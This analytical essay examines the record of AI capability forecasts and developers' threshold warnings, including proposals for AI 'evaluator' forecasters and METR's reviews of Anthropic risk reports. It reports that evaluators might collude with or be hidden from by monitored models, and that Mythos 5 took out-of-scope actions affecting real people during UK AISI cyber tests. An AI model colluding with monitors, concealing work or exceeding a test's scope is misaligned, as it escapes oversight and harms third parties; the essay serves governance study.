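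People who follow AI closely did much better over a single year. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly its social media followers and newsletter readers. Many were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table shows their results, taken from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

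| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
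| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for SWE-bench and Cybench were very close to the 87% and 66% that Pimpale and colleagues got for January 2026 by fitting curves, so human judgement added little to extrapolating the trend. On Cybench it may have made the forecasts less accurate. Many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, but companies published them.

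The survey's out-of-date starting figure explains only part of why the revenue forecast was low. The correct figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have taken it to $19 billion at most.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill, but they show that scores can depend heavily on how a question is resolved. A respondent could have been right about how little a model would help a novice and still have scored badly on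 the weapons question, because the answer depended on OpenAI's own classification, and the company has sometimes raised a level only because it couldn't rule out a danger. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

The survey ran again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

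### AI 2027 grades itself

The AI Futures Project also published AI 2027, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months (12 ÷ 0.65). In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

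Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about ten points too high, but OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion they predicted. Their overall grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, so they averaged by category to stop compute from dominating, which gave 65%. A simple average of the 15 gives 75%. Their grade for time horizons also varies, from 66% to 104% of the predicted pace, because the curve they originally published contained an error and didn't match their model. To their credit, they published all these figures, but a less open forecaster could report only the flattering ones.

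Nine months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's speed-up of research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, based on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from the team's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. METR's estimate is uncertain, but an agency that had relaxed its schedule in February because progress was running behind AI 2027 would have had to tighten it again in November.

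### The EU's plan to pool forecasts

Under Measure 1.1 of the EU's Code of Practice, developers can draw on pooled forecasts when they estimate how soon their models will reach the next risk tier. In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code, chaired by the AI Office, discussed how this might work. Developers would answer a common set of questions about once or twice a year, and their answers would be combined anonymously.

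The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision since then. At the taskforce's July meeting, members discussed monitoring models after release, what a company may do when a competitor releases an unsafe model, and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The meeting ended with an overview of current initiatives, which may have included the forecasts.

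If the plan goes ahead, the wording of the questions will matter a lot. Suppose five companies each see a 10% chance that their own next model will cross a dangerous threshold. The median is 10%, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one model crosses is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The true figure is probably lower because the companies use similar methods, but a public agency preparing for the first dangerous model would still badly underestimate the risk if it relied on the median. It would do better to ask every company when the first model from any developer will cross the threshold, and take the median of those answers.

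The pool would also have gaps, because neither Meta nor any of the leading Chinese developers is on the European Commission's list of signatories. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and xAI has signed the safety chapter.

### Reasons to forecast early or late

A company has a reason to predict a dangerous capability late if the prediction would oblige it to build expensive safeguards, and early if it wants investors, recruits or attention. Executives' public predictions seldom trigger any duties, so the public record so far mostly reflects the second incentive. Todd found that company leaders were the main group to have been too optimistic about AI progress, though only slightly. Advances they expected in six months typically took between six and 18. A regulator could correct for that bias in interviews and essays, but shouldn't apply the same correction to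 legal filings, where companies may instead predict capabilities too late.

Anonymity weakens both motives, because nobody can praise or blame a company for a forecast they can't trace to it. Using the median also limits how far one company can shift the result. Suppose five developers predict that the first dangerous model will arrive in 6, 9, 12, 14 and 30 months. If the company that believes 6 reports 24 instead, the median moves only from 12 months to 14. But anonymity doesn't correct a bias that all the companies share, and if even the regulator can't see who made each forecast, nobody can find out which companies forecast accurately.

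Scoring past forecasts rewards honesty in principle. A company that believes the chance of crossing is 40% can expect a Brier score of 0.24 if it reports 40%, and a worse score of 0.38 if it reports 3%. But in the earlier example, a safeguard costing $200 million was worth building only if the chance was above 4%. The company could avoid that cost by reporting 3%, and the worse score won't deter it unless scores have consequences. Scores also accumulate slowly when companies answer only once or twice a year, and a forecast about 2030 can't be scored until the event happens or the date arrives. Short-term questions would produce scores sooner, but the 2022 tournament found no relationship between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. A good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead therefore gives little reason to trust someone's estimate of the chance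 of a catastrophe.

Outside forecasters don't pay for the safeguards, so they have less reason to bias their answers, but they also know less about what companies are building. Their record is mixed, with superforecasters coming closest on the laboratory trial but doing worst on the tournament's AI questions. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* expresses doubt that their skill carries over to the AI questions that matter most for decisions.

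These remedies work better together. The AI Office could keep the companies' names to itself, publish only the combined forecast, and score each company on short-term questions such as its next model's benchmark results. It could also put the same questions to outsiders and ask a company to explain any forecast date much later than theirs.

### AI forecasters inside the laboratories

In June 2026 the economist Jason Abaluck proposed taking the forecast out of the company's hands altogether. Under the plan in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, AI systems with inside access would make the forecasts, and a high enough probability of disaster would trigger regulation. It would work like this:

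1. A government agency or outside body builds several forecasting systems, called evaluators, on different frontier models.
2. The evaluators get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer.
3. Each independently forecasts the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carries on as planned. It also forecasts more common events, so that people can check its accuracy.
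4. If the probability of disaster passes a set level, frontier development pauses while people carry out an audit.
5. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low enough for a fixed period.

One sample question is about a hypothetical release of GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biosecurity safeguards. The evaluators would estimate the chance that, by June 2029, a biological incident kills at least a million people, with access to the model being a substantial factor.

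Abaluck argues that if-then commitments can take effect too late because they apply only once a model has shown a dangerous capability. Forecasts could trigger action sooner, and evaluators could update them far more often than a human panel could.

Several objections concern security. An evaluator built on Claude could leak OpenAI's secrets to Anthropic, so Abaluck would run evaluators on isolated systems that release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Evaluators might also collude with the models they monitor, so Abaluck would not let developers know which evaluators were in use. Companies that hid information would face fines, loss of permission to train models and, in some cases, prosecution. Abaluck accepts that a model might hide code from the evaluators and that nobody can entirely prevent this.

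Another question is whether AI systems forecast well enough. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting, scores models mainly on real events. Using its data, Abaluck found that the best models of 2025 and 2026 were more accurate than those of 2024 and about as accurate as the median forecast from members of the public, but less accurate than superforecasters. AI evaluators would have inside information that the public and superforecasters lack, though nobody has yet shown how much it would help. Abaluck therefore wants the evaluators to prove their accuracy against human forecasters before anyone relies on them, and would add superforecasters' forecasts until the evaluators catch up.

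That average may obscure a weakness relevant to forecasting AI capabilities, because more capable models can make worse forecasts when growth has been accelerating and might suddenly stop. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) showed models the rising part of 50 simulated epidemics and asked how many new infections there would be later, after a public-health measure had brought cases down. The correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was −0.62, so stronger models tended to do worse. When the numbers grew linearly before a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61.

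Tests on records of American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962 gave a similar result. Stronger models forecast better two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). They detected the growth sooner and raised their highest estimates to match it, so they overshot badly when an outbreak faded. In one test on Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

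The Brier score can miss this failure because it usually checks a forecast at only one cut-off. Suppose two models both give a 40% chance of more than 1,000 cases, but one gives a 10% chance of more than 2,000 and the other a 10% chance of more than 50,000 (invented figures). If there are 800 cases, both get the same Brier score on the 1,000-case question. Merrill and colleagues therefore used the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible cut-off:

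CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of z or less, y is the actual result, and 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The model that gave a non-negligible probability to 50,000 cases scores much worse. ForecastBench uses Brier scores, so Abaluck's evidence that models are improving would not reveal this problem.

AI progress has been exponential, but it may slow down. A tendency to extend the trend helps forecasters as long as the trend continues, and in 2026 it would have served them better than caution did. If progress slows, evaluators with this tendency could keep predicting disaster, and under Abaluck's plan their predictions would halt the industry.

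Evaluators would at least know what they were forecasting. When Merrill and colleagues told models that the data were COVID-19 cases in a named country, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the subject helped less with measles and did not help with hyperinflation, although the models nearly always recognised the crisis when asked directly. The researchers chose their COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trend had broken, so those results don't show how often models would fail in practice. The measles data avoid this problem because they include every season with usable records. Before using evaluators, a regulator could test them for the weakness by scoring their forecasts with CRPS, or with Brier scores at several extreme cut-offs, as the researchers recommend.

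No such test can establish whether an evaluator is right about catastrophes, because they are too rare. Suppose an evaluator gives a 1% chance of disaster 100 separate times and no disaster follows. That would happen 37% of the time if the true risk were 1%, and still 5% of the time if it were 3%. A pause also prevents anyone from learning whether the release would have caused harm. Abaluck does not set a trigger level, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. For a disaster that large, the rule for deciding whether to prepare would justify action at a much lower probability, where an evaluator's errors are hardest to detect. At those levels, a regulator could use a rising forecast to choose which developer to audit first, and let the auditors decide whether to pause.

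## Developers' warnings compared with what happened

A developer knows more about its next model than any outside forecaster, because it chose the training recipe and can test the model during training. Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all warned publicly that a model might soon cross a dangerous capability threshold. When a model then crossed the threshold, or its developer treated it as having crossed, it was one to five months after the warning. A company can finish misuse filters in that time if it has already started on them, but a public agency that needs 18 months can't prepare in time. It is also hard to tell how many warnings were right, because the company that gave the warning usually decided whether it had come true.

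| Developer and danger | Public warning | Grounds | What happened | Were safeguards ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | February 2025: the next model may well need stronger safeguards | Tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | May 2025: Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed | Yes, though Anthropic had just narrowed its security standard |
| OpenAI, biological weapons | February and June 2025: models will soon reach High | Biology tests | July 2025: OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High | Yes, early versions were already running on o3 |
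| Google, cyberattacks | June 2025: a model might reach the critical level within months | Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold | No model had reached the level by November 2025 | Google sped up its work on them |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | December 2025: any new model could reach High | Hacking scores rose from 27% to 76% in three months | February 2026: OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Against misuse, yes; a watchdog disputed the rest |
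| Anthropic, cyberattacks | March 2026: models will soon be able to exploit the flaws they find | Claude Opus 4.6's work on the Firefox browser | April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview could do so | No, so Anthropic restricted access |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | November 2026: threshold met, judging by expected models | Overall rate of progress | METR thinks models may already have crossed in July | The threshold mainly triggers outside review |

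### Biological weapons

In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a report on the model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic wrote that there was "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 protections. Anthropic based this on its latest tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons.

The next model, Claude Opus 4, came out twelve weeks later. In one of Anthropic's trials, people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, but it did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed it. The filters were ready on the day of release. The security measures met Anthropic's standard partly because the company had amended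 it eight days before the release to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI gave its first warning in the same month as Anthropic. In the system card for its deep research tool, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It repeated the warning in June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), where it said it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold, meaning that they could give meaningful help to novices with basic training. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach that threshold, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025). Four weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe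 harm.

The June warning contained no test scores or dates, so outsiders could not judge how well founded it was. OpenAI conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

OpenAI's preparations are easier to praise. It had already put early versions of its safeguards on models below the threshold, such as o3, and used the experience to improve its automated systems and fix problems in human review. This is a good way to gain time, because a filter that fails on a weaker model does less harm. Heidecke thought the finished system would need "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), and no company is likely to achieve that on its first attempt.

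It is still unclear whether the models of 2025 were that dangerous. The best evidence is Active Site's trial, which found no significant benefit from the models of that summer. But only nine of the 153 novices completed all three laboratory tasks, too few to conclude that the warnings were a false alarm. The 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

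Later evidence tends to support the warnings. In February 2026 Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk. By October, Amodei was writing that the company had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people, and that it had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the statement. Amodei cited the trial results as a reason for the company's strong filters, but the filters were in place well over a year earlier.

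OpenAI has also kept its precautionary wording. In the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a later model, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the launch as High in biology and chemistry, as it had for GPT-5.5. Treating a model as High determines which safeguards it gets, but it makes forecasts hard to check because nobody establishes when the model crossed the High threshold.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's next warning had clearer grounds. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, reported results on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels".

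Expressed as odds, the score rose more than eightfold in three months, from 0.37 (0.27 / 0.73) to 3.2 (0.76 / 0.24), or about a doubling every month. The odds on the Remote Labor Index grew by a factor of only 1.29 a month. Part of the jump may come from comparing a general model with one specialised for programming, so these two scores are weak evidence of a trend. Another three months at the same pace would have taken the score to about 96%, too high for the exercises to be useful for further warning.

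The exercises are also much easier than the tasks that define the High threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A score of 76% on practice systems is a reason to worry, but no one has published a formula that relates such scores to the threshold.

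OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, released eight days after the warning, did not reach High capability. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, eight weeks after the warning, as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The safeguards against misuse were largely in place. A programme giving vetted security professionals fuller access, which was only planned in December, opened the same day.

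Although the forecast was right, it is disputed whether OpenAI had all the safeguards its own rules required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards called for in its framework, which are meant to guard against a model that is highly capable at hacking acting on its own, for example by deceiving its developers. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were needed only for models that can also work independently over long periods, which it believed this model could not do.

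Of the developers' warnings, Google's came closest to being too early. In its June 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google disclosed that the Pro model had reached the alert threshold for the company's first critical level of cyber capability. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level in the next few months, so it began testing more often and sped up work on safeguards.

Five months later Google released Gemini 3 Pro and judged that it had also passed the alert threshold but not the critical level. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with six for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but completed none of a newer, harder set from start to finish.

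Google had called the crossing possible, not likely, so its forecast wasn't wrong. An alert threshold that never triggers early is probably set too close to the danger. But Google chose the threshold, wrote the harder challenges and judged the result, so an outsider can't tell whether the warning was premature or the harder test delayed the finding. Either way, the loss was small, because the early alarm led only to some extra testing and to safeguards being finished before they were strictly needed.

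### What Anthropic predicted about Mythos

The largest surprise in the record is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. It could also turn flaws into working attacks. In one test on Firefox, it produced 181 working exploits, compared with two from Claude Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts.

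Anthropic does not appear to have published a numerical forecast of this. Its policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so it was not obliged to estimate when a model would cross one. It did give a general warning in March 2026. Writing about its work with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, it said that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but that the gap was unlikely to last very long.

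The gap closed a month later. The qualitative forecast was good, but Anthropic staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since late February, so the company may have been describing something it had already begun to see.

Two successes in several hundred attempts show that the model can sometimes complete every step, and the success rate may rise sharply within a model or two. A rate below 1% is easy to dismiss, like the small benchmark gains that misled Todd. Anthropic added that it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to exploit software. The skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, so a forecaster who tracked only cybersecurity training would have missed it.

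The size of the jump also matters for alert thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), puts the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at several release cycles' worth of progress. In the earlier example, a buffer of 2.8 covered the progress expected between two tests. If one model makes three test intervals' worth of progress at once, the buffer has to be about 23 (2.8 × 2.8 × 2.8, using the unrounded value of 2.8). For a threshold of eight hours, the alert would have to go off at tasks that take an expert 21 minutes.

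Not every measure shows a leap of this kind, and a model can be far ahead of expectations in one dangerous skill while its general ability stays on trend. When METR tested the later Mythos 5 on software and research tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it still sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR thought it probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

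Because its safeguards were not ready for a general release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave access only to some companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei later listed this delay among the decisions that had cost the company most. The delay substituted for a forecast by giving Anthropic time after training that it had not set aside beforehand. But restricted access is only a temporary answer, because other developers can train a comparable model, and it gives no protection if someone steals the weights.

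Safeguards prepared for release may also be missing during testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 on capture-the-flag exercises with Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers have good reason to remove safeguards, because they need to know what the model can do without them. But they need other protections in their place, such as a network with no outside access, and a forecast of High capability should have prompted someone to set these up. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

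### Why the warnings are hard to score

None of the warnings was clearly a forecast made before training. Measured from the earliest public statement, OpenAI's notice was about 20 weeks on biology and eight on cyberattacks, and Anthropic's was twelve weeks on biology and about four on Mythos. In the invented calendar used earlier, with release in month 12, a warning 20 weeks ahead would come in month 7, when post-training begins, and one eight weeks ahead would come in month 10, when the developer is testing the finished model.

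Real schedules differ, but in most of these cases the companies were probably looking at partly trained models. In June 2025 OpenAI described tests that run during training to give "early and regular snapshots" of what a model can do. Warnings based on such tests should be more accurate than warnings based on scaling laws, but they are weak evidence of how well anyone can predict a model's capabilities before training starts.

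A company may have made earlier forecasts in private. OpenAI must have expected a biology problem well before June 2025, since it had already built the filters. Weight security depends on those private forecasts, but outsiders can't check them, and a public agency can act only on what the company publishes.

The warnings' wording makes them harder to score. If Anthropic's "substantial probability" meant 30%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49, and if it meant 80%, the score is 0.04. OpenAI's policy of planning as though each new model could reach High can't be scored, because no result would contradict it.

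The company also has some control over the outcome. If a developer says its next model may need stronger safeguards, and then applies them because it can't rule the danger out, it has made its own prediction come true. The timing of a declaration that a model has crossed a threshold could depend on when the filters are ready as well as on what the model can do. A company with working filters loses little by making the declaration, while a company without them has to delay a release. Karnofsky describes pressure inside Anthropic not to find that a model had crossed, which suggests the concern is real. In both biology cases, the declaration and the safeguards came together, which could reflect either good planning or a convenient delay in declaring.

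Five or six cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. They also come from only three developers, all of which publish more about their safety tests than most of their competitors. Companies that publish no warnings can't be included in the comparison.

A regulator could, with little effort, make developers' warnings easier to compare with what happened by asking that each one include a probability, a date and a test. For example, OpenAI could have written in December 2025 that there was a 60% chance (an invented figure) that one of its models would complete a named attack on a defended practice network by March 2026. Someone outside the company could then have run the test.

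### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers have begun to check some of these judgements. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risk from its own models. It has repeatedly agreed that the risk was low, relying on reasons that may not apply to the next model.

In 2025 Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 taking harmful actions on their own that contributed to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. The next spring, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6, but added that METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

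Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May but thought Anthropic's report didn't contain enough evidence to establish this. METR was persuaded partly by evidence that emerged after release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A developer can't have evidence like that before release, let alone before training.

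The review most relevant to the next model is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

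Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A simple calculation shows why this is a problem for a stronger model. Suppose that catastrophe requires three things: the model has harmful aims, it is capable enough to act on them, and the safeguards fail. With invented figures of 10%, 1% and 50%, each conditional on the ones before it, the risk is:

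0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

If the next model has a 20% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises from 0.05% to 1%. To keep it at 0.05%, Anthropic would have to cut the product of the other two factors to a twentieth of its current value. A company that relies on limited capability therefore needs better safeguards, better alignment or a reliable forecast that the next model will also be limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its case that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

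Doubts about detection make a reassuring report weaker evidence of safety. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company's methods correctly clear 95% of safe models. A clean result lowers that 20% to under 3% if the methods wrongly clear 10% of dangerous models, but only to about 14% if they wrongly clear 60%. Jurkovic and colleagues gave no error rates, but their doubts suggest that Anthropic shouldn't treat its July finding as strong evidence about the model it plans to train in January.

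The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

In November METR published two reviews based on much greater access. The first, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, basing this on future models. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, this apparently early forecast came almost four months late.

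METR's greater access gave the public little more to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation, though another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different one.

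### Anthropic's delay before its next model

Before there was a model to test, Anthropic postponed pre-training by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. It had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

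This is the closest any of these companies has come to the planning that forecasts are meant to support. But Anthropic did not publish a forecast of the model's capabilities or a test of whether the higher standard had been met. If training starts in January, outsiders will know that Anthropic thinks the standard has been met, but not how it reached that conclusion.

The six-week delay will do little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and its results have wide ranges, but even several times the median estimate would be under three weeks.

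This is probably because only one large run stops. Anthropic continues its research, so the run that starts in January can use whatever its staff have learned in the meantime, and competitors carry on. Lifland estimates much longer delays from waiting periods of the kind Amodei proposes. If Anthropic kept to its experimental 14-day wait while AI comes to automate research, full automation of AI research would arrive a median of about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone it by about two months. The effect is larger because the wait for each new model interrupts the process by which better models speed up research.

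Two to three days is a fair measure of how much the delay slows AI down, but Anthropic's main aim was to improve its own security and alignment. For that aim, the relevant figure is six weeks, because the model that needs protecting will not exist until later. The benefit depends on what the security team can finish by January.

The shorter figure is the one that matters to anyone outside Anthropic, because they have to be ready for the first dangerous model from any developer. Anthropic's delay gives less than a week to a health agency preparing for AI-assisted outbreaks, or to a power company repairing its software before attackers can use AI to find the flaws.
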